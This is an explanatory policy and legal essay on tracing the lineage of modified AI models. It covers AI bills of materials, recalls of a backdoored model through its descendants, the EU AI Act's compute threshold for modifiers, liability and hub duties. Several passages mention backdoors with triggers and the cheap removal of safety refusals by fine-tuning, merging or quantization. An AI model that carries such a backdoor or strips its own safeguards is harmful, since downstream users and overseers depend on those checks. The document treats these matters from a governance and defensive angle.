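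Friedman and Leiserson include lineage in their proposed starting list of fields and call it critical for tracing inherited risks, but they warn that merges and extensive retraining can make it hard to document precisely. Many large commercial developers also treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson still want the standard to keep these fields, with each gap marked as unknown.

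Their plan is to build demand before the standard is finished. Governments would first require contractors to keep an internal inventory good enough to assess newly discovered flaws. An official would have 540 days to settle the minimum elements, and contracts would have to require AIBOMs within 180 days after that. In the first stage, customers would have to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is adequate, but even an internal inventory would help with a recall.

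### Recalling a flaw in B

Suppose B's developer discovers a backdoor in the weights published in March. The June replacement doesn't have it, but M's creator copied B in April. A company now uses Q in a customer-service product, and B's developer has never heard of M or Q. CycloneDX has a `descendants` field, but the developer could list M there only after learning that it exists.

The warning therefore has to reach the company through a search. B's developer publishes a security advisory that identifies the March weights by commit hash and file hash. The file hash also identifies exact copies of B that people may have uploaded under other names. The company searches its AIBOMs for both hashes, including the pedigree sections, since a program that checks only the main list of components could miss an ancestor. It then searches for each affected model it finds, and repeats this until no new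 ones appear.

| Record the company has for Q | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Full pedigree, like the sample record | Finds Q immediately, because B's commit is in Q's own record |
| Only M listed as the parent | Finds Q if the company can also get M's record |
| Generated from Q's hub page | Finds nothing |

The full pedigree is worth repeating in Q's record because that record will still contain B's commit if M's creator deletes M and its record. A link from Q to M would then no longer work. CISA allows both full pedigrees and links, but accepts links only if the recipient can open all the linked records.

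Recording the exact revision also prevents false alarms. Someone who merged the June weights into another model has nothing to fix. If both records gave only the name "developer-b/B", the company would have to investigate both models.

When the search finds nothing, the company should check whether Q's record is complete before concluding that Q doesn't descend from B. If the record marks Q's parent as unknown, Q belongs on a list of models to investigate, perhaps by comparing its weights with those of B and B's known descendants.

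If the record lists B, Q might have the backdoor, but merging and rounding can weaken or remove it. Software companies use a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to state whether a known flaw affects a product. The company could list its product as under investigation while it tests Q with the trigger from the advisory, then change the status to affected or not affected.

Repair is harder than with the date library, because switching to B's June weights doesn't change M or Q. If M's creator doesn't release a new version, the company can make its own by merging B's June weights with the recorded version of C in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4, then rounding the result to 4 bits. It would have to write a new record with the June commit and test the new model from the beginning, since the June weights could change more than the backdoor. If the old record didn't include the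 proportions, the company would have to estimate them from the weights or stop using Q.

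## Deciding who answers for a modified model

Suppose the customer-service product that runs on Q gives someone advice that leads to an injury. A complete bill of materials would list every model behind the product, but it wouldn't determine which developer is liable for the injury. Regulation gives developers duties before any harm occurs, and liability law determines who pays afterward. The two use different tests, so a developer with no regulatory duties for a model may still owe compensation for damage it causes.

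### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The main duties fall on a model's provider, the person or organization that develops it (or has it developed) and supplies it in the EU under its own name as part of a commercial activity, which can include releasing it for free. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the result.

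The European Commission (2025) addressed this gap in guidelines dated 18 July 2025. In its view, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. Its indicator of a significant change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

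A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead.

| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | 1/3 × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 1/3 × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced, and the Commission uses 10²³ as its indicator for a general-purpose model. Most models in each class took more compute than these figures, so the fallback is usually lower than a third of the original model's actual training compute. A modifier who doesn't know that compute can therefore become a provider after less additional training. Developers can prevent this problem by publishing a model's size and the amount of training data.

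Modifiers above the threshold must document their changes for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties cover only the modification, so B's developer would describe the fine-tuning data but not A's pretraining data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the new model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

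Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements unless their model has systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in an open-source license, but not a limit to noncommercial use. If M inherited such a limit from C, its creator presumably wouldn't qualify for the exemption by labeling M "MIT".

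There is no sign that the one-third rule changed in 2026. The European Commission repeated it in an FAQ that April, and in May the official page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no revised version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, but the official page shows that they are from 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in the summer, but the changes Mayer Brown describes mainly concern high-risk systems, deadlines and sexual deepfakes. However, the Commission says that its approach may change as modifiers use more compute.

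The main change was in enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.

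To apply the rule, a regulator needs to know which model the modifier started from, how much compute went into that model, how much the modifier added, and who supplied the result commercially. Release dates matter too, because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could modify such a model now and need information that the original provider doesn't yet have to supply.

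### Four changes measured against the line

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If A has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸.

| Change | Compute relative to the original training | Over one-third? |
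|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning A on 100 million tokens | 0.0007% | No |
| Merging B and C into M | Practically 0% | No |
| Rounding M to 4 bits | Practically 0% | No |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes |

The fine-tuner would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 50,000 times as many as it used. Reaching the fallback threshold would take about 700 billion tokens, still far more than a typical fine-tune uses.

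The last row comes from Cursor's statement that about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5. If the rest was Cursor's own training, Cursor used three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, assuming the model is general enough for the Act to cover.

Cursor might also have the heavier duties for systemic risk. When the Commission calculates a model's total compute, it includes the training behind any weights the developer started from. Composer 2's total would be four times that of Kimi K2.5, so it would pass 10²⁵ operations if K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. A modifier can therefore have duties that the parent's developer never had. A regulator would need compute records from both companies to settle this, since Cursor gave only a rough fraction.

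Merges complicate the same calculation. The Commission counts the compute used to train the weights that went into a merge, but doesn't explain what to do when the parents share an ancestor. If A had taken 6 × 10²⁴ operations, adding the totals for B and C would give M more than 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But A was trained only once, so it makes more sense to count its compute once. That requires a lineage graph, because a list of M's parents doesn't show that they have A in common.

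Long chains create the opposite problem. Suppose five developers in a row each add training equal to 30% of A's original compute. Together they add 150%, but none of them crosses the threshold alone, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up changes by different developers. To assess the total effect, a regulator would need to know how much compute each developer used, which hardly any model card includes.

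The rule also gives commercial developers a reason to name their parent models. If a company claimed to have trained a light fine-tune from scratch and regulators believed it, the company would have a provider's duties for the entire model. Naming the parent would show that it probably has none of these duties.

### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

The compute rule works badly for safety. Light fine-tuning, merging, and rounding a model's weights can all weaken its refusals, and each uses a negligible share of the original compute. Someone who removed the refusals on purpose could stay just as far below the compute threshold.

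Such a change could still make someone a provider, because compute is only an indicator and the test is whether the change was significant. But the European Commission says in a separate FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third threshold. A company that reads the FAQ will reasonably conclude that a change below that threshold creates no duties. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

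It is also unclear who is responsible for a model modified below the line. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the burden could fall on the original provider, the modifier or both. The Commission justifies giving duties to large modifiers partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider of an advanced open model should consider the smaller changes it can foresee, including cheap removal of safeguards. But most models on a hub aren't advanced enough for those duties, so this part of the Act doesn't require anyone to assess the risk of such changes to them.

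### Measuring the change in behavior

An alternative is to test how much the modification changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Outside experts wrote the study, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published it.

One compares what the models can do. A tester measures each model's level in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

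d = Σ |original levelᵢ − modified levelᵢ|

If A's levels are 4, 3, 5 and 2 and B's are 4, 2, 5 and 3, the distance is 2. As long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones, the distances between successive models in a chain add up to the distance between the first and the last. This would solve the problem of the five developers, because a tester could compare the last model directly with A without knowing how much compute anyone had used.

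The other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance. With k options per question, and with p₁ and p₂ as the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, the formulas are

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

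For example, suppose there are four options and the averages are 0.8 and 0.7. Chance agreement is then 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.79, the similarity is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the models always agree with full confidence, and 0 means they agree as much as two independent models would.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because it detects broad changes and depends less on the choice of questions. But it could easily miss a lost safeguard. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have the same abilities as before and differ only in its willingness to use them. The researchers recognize that such a change in tendencies can alter a model's risks, and they leave measuring tendencies to future work. The second method could be aimed at a particular subject, but a multiple-choice test may not show what a model will do when someone asks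 it for help with a crime.

The study doesn't set a threshold for either method, because the researchers consider that a policy decision. They call the work "moderately burdensome" but don't estimate the money or hours it would take. To reduce the burden, they suggest experiments to find which easily measured features of a modification predict the change in behavior. A regulator might, for instance, round the weights of several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure how their capabilities change. If the number of bits predicted the change well, later modifiers could report that number instead of running the full tests.

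Behavioral testing also depends on lineage. The tester needs the exact version of the parent that the modifier used, and that version may no longer exist. The regulator would have to decide whether to compare M with B, C or A, because the study's method assumes a single original model.

The compute rule is easier to apply, because a developer can use it before training begins, without choosing a benchmark or running any tests. It is also proportionate to the size of the model. The Commission argues that a modification above the threshold will probably have used a lot of new data, which is when a copyright policy and a data summary become useful. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who has to do paperwork, but much weaker reasons to use it to decide who has to check a model's safety.

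In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with a review of whether the modification created or increased a risk. This would cover dangerous changes that use little compute, but it would be less predictable than a threshold alone, since two developers could make the same change and judge the risk differently.

### Modified models in high-risk systems

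A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, regardless of compute. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even if it didn't change the weights. For hiring tools, a provider's duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

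If the company changes an existing high-risk system, it may need a new conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This depends on whether the change affects compliance or the intended purpose in a way the original assessment didn't anticipate. Replacing the model inside a hiring tool with Q could easily qualify. The regulator would compare the old and new versions with the original assessment, so the company should record which model it used and when it switched.

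Under the Act, the original provider of a system generally has to help a new provider with its assessment, unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Component suppliers must also agree in writing on what information they will provide. A company that downloaded Q from an anonymous source has nobody to make that agreement with. CERRE also finds that modifiers have no direct duty to tell the original provider about a change, so A's developer might never learn that somebody had built a hiring tool on a descendant of A.

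### Liability for a defective model

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, allows injured people to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. It expressly includes software as a product, and a component can be intangible. It doesn't mention model weights, but they probably count at least as a component of the product that runs them.

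Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of property or data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Hacker and Holweg describe four plausible failures of modified models. Two could lead to a claim under these rules: a chatbot encouraging suicide, and a maintenance assistant endangering workers by relying on outdated manuals. The other two, a false accusation against a professor and discrimination against insurance customers, would generally need a different legal basis, such as defamation or equality law.

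#### Who can be liable

| Potential defendant | Basis of liability | Useful defense |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | The product was defective | The defect probably arose after the product left the maker's control |
| Maker of a component | The component was defective and made the finished product defective | The defect came from the finished product's design or its maker's instructions |
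| Someone who substantially modified a product and then supplied it | The modified product was defective | The defect concerns a part that the modification didn't affect |

Where product-safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the directive applies its own test. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Compute isn't part of this test, and the Commission says its guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the AI Act. A fine-tuner who removed a safeguard using 0.0007% of the original compute could therefore be liable as a manufacturer without being a provider under the AI Act.

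Hacker and Holweg would rather align the two laws, so that anyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer, and vice versa. That would be simpler for businesses, but it would work only with a risk-based test like theirs. If courts adopted the one-third threshold on its own, almost no modifier would count as a manufacturer.

Modifiers can more easily show that they did not cause a defect in a machine than in a neural network. Someone who replaces a car's brakes can show that the work did not affect a faulty airbag. Fine-tuning can affect any of a model's answers, even if the developer trains only an adapter, so the developer cannot rule out an effect in the same way. The best evidence would probably come from testing the parent model. If it gives the same dangerous answer to the same prompt with the same settings, the developer of the fine-tuned model has a good argument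 that the defect was already there.

Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model for this reason. They also say that if the base model behaves well under standard tests, the fault can reasonably be attributed to the customization. That inference is too strong for a claim about a particular injury, because a base model can pass standard tests and still be the source of the behavior. A court should look for results from running the incident's prompt on both the base model and the customized one.

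#### Joint liability and the open-source exemption

If several parties are liable for the same damage, each owes the injured person the full amount and can then try to recover a share from the others. This makes a claim over a merged model much easier, because the injured person can leave it to the defendants to dispute whether B or C contributed more to M's behavior.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If B, C, M and Q came from hobbyists, the injured person probably couldn't claim against those hobbyists under these rules. The company that put Q in its customer-service product would be liable for the finished product, including any defect in Q. It might be able to share the cost with A's developer, but only if A was defective and was released commercially.

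A's position is less certain. Its developer gives the weights away but restricts certain uses, so A may not count as free and open-source software. The release could also be commercial if the developer used it to sell related services. To settle these points, the parties would need the license that came with the exact version of A and evidence of how its developer made money from it. They would also need A's release date, which could determine which law applies to A even if the customer-service product is clearly new enough for the directive.

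#### Getting the evidence

Injured people rarely have access to training logs or merge recipes. Under the directive, someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons.

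A match between Q's weights and M's could help make a claim plausible. The claimant could then ask the company for its bill of materials, its test results and the exact file it used. But even under an order, the company can only produce records that exist. If it never recorded where Q came from, the claimant may still win, but the company will then struggle to recover anything from the developers further up the chain.

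Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Manufacturers normally have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released, but countries can restrict it. A claimant should check whether the national law is in force and whether it restricts this defense, which could decide a case about a hidden backdoor.

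### How US law differs

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and the rules for modified products come from court decisions. Many states allow a manufacturer to argue that someone else's substantial modification caused the injury. A component supplier is typically liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially helped integrate it into a defective product. A developer that only posts weights on a hub would have a good argument that it took no part in building the final product, so a claimant would need to show that the defect was already in the weights.

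US law is less settled than EU law on whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims about a chatbot app's design could proceed. It also allowed claims against Google, which the plaintiff accused of supplying a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case didn't establish how far liability extends up a chain of models.

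Under California's law AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, so evidence about which step introduced a behavior still matters.

California's SB 53 also uses compute, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuners at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a third of the original compute, because the modifier doesn't need to know anything about the parent model. But it also misses changes that remove safeguards with little compute or money.

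### What hub operators have to do

A hub operator has few duties for the models that other people upload. In the Commission's view, the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the company that hosts the repository. The operator's position would change if it modified a model itself and released the result under its own name.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. It must give people a way to report such content, but it has no general duty to monitor uploads, so a hub doesn't have to compare Q's weights with those of known models or check that Q's license is correct. If A's developer reports Q as an unlawful copy, the hub has to consider the report, and a confirmed match between the two models' weights would make it much harder to dismiss.

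The Product Liability Directive goes a little further for some online marketplaces. A platform that lets consumers buy from traders can be liable if it presents a product as coming from itself or a trader under its control, and then fails to identify a responsible supplier within a month of being asked. A free download from a clearly named user's page wouldn't normally meet these conditions. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what users post, but it isn't clear that this covers model weights.

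Hubs have few duties, but they hold some of the best evidence. An operator may know which account uploaded Q and when, and what M's page looked like before its creator deleted it. A claimant who can't identify the stranger may need a court order to get those records, and should quickly ask the hub to preserve them. If the stranger signed up with a throwaway email address, the records may not identify them.

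### Proposals for downstream developers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, in their paper on regulating downstream developers, consider three approaches for regulators: placing duties on downstream developers directly, requiring the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, or relying on voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules. They expect that duties for original developers will be necessary, and think regulating downstream developers directly may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

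The second approach is easier to enforce because there are far fewer original developers. It works best when the developer keeps control of the weights and can limit what customers train the model to do. It is much less effective for open weights. A's developer can make safeguards harder to remove, publish warnings and choose not to release a dangerous model, but it can't supervise B's developer after the download.

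Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model in general conditions and the modifier test the new model in the setting where people will use it. Both would list the ways the model could fail and rate each one by severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Small businesses would have simpler compliance duties but the same liability. This division of work is sensible because A's developer can't know that a company will use a descendant of A for medical advice, and the company usually can't inspect A's training.

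They also suggest a public database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Regulators could use it to look up each registered model's parent, version and compute, and to find a model's descendants when somebody discovers a flaw in it. It would be most reliable for companies with a reputation to protect. An anonymous uploader like Q's would have little reason to register, so somebody would still have to find those models by comparing weights.

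CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates to a high-risk system add up to a substantial modification. The same check could apply to chains of models, but someone would have to be responsible for it. The last commercial developer in the chain is the most practical choice, since that developer has the finished model and earns money from it. Hobbyists could have a much lighter duty, such as naming the exact version of the parent model they used.

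For commercial releases, regulators could keep the one-third compute threshold for documentation and require a short safety comparison with the parent model for modifications of any size. The comparison would catch many of the changes that use too little compute to meet the threshold, and its results would give a court or regulator a dated record of what the modifier knew at release.
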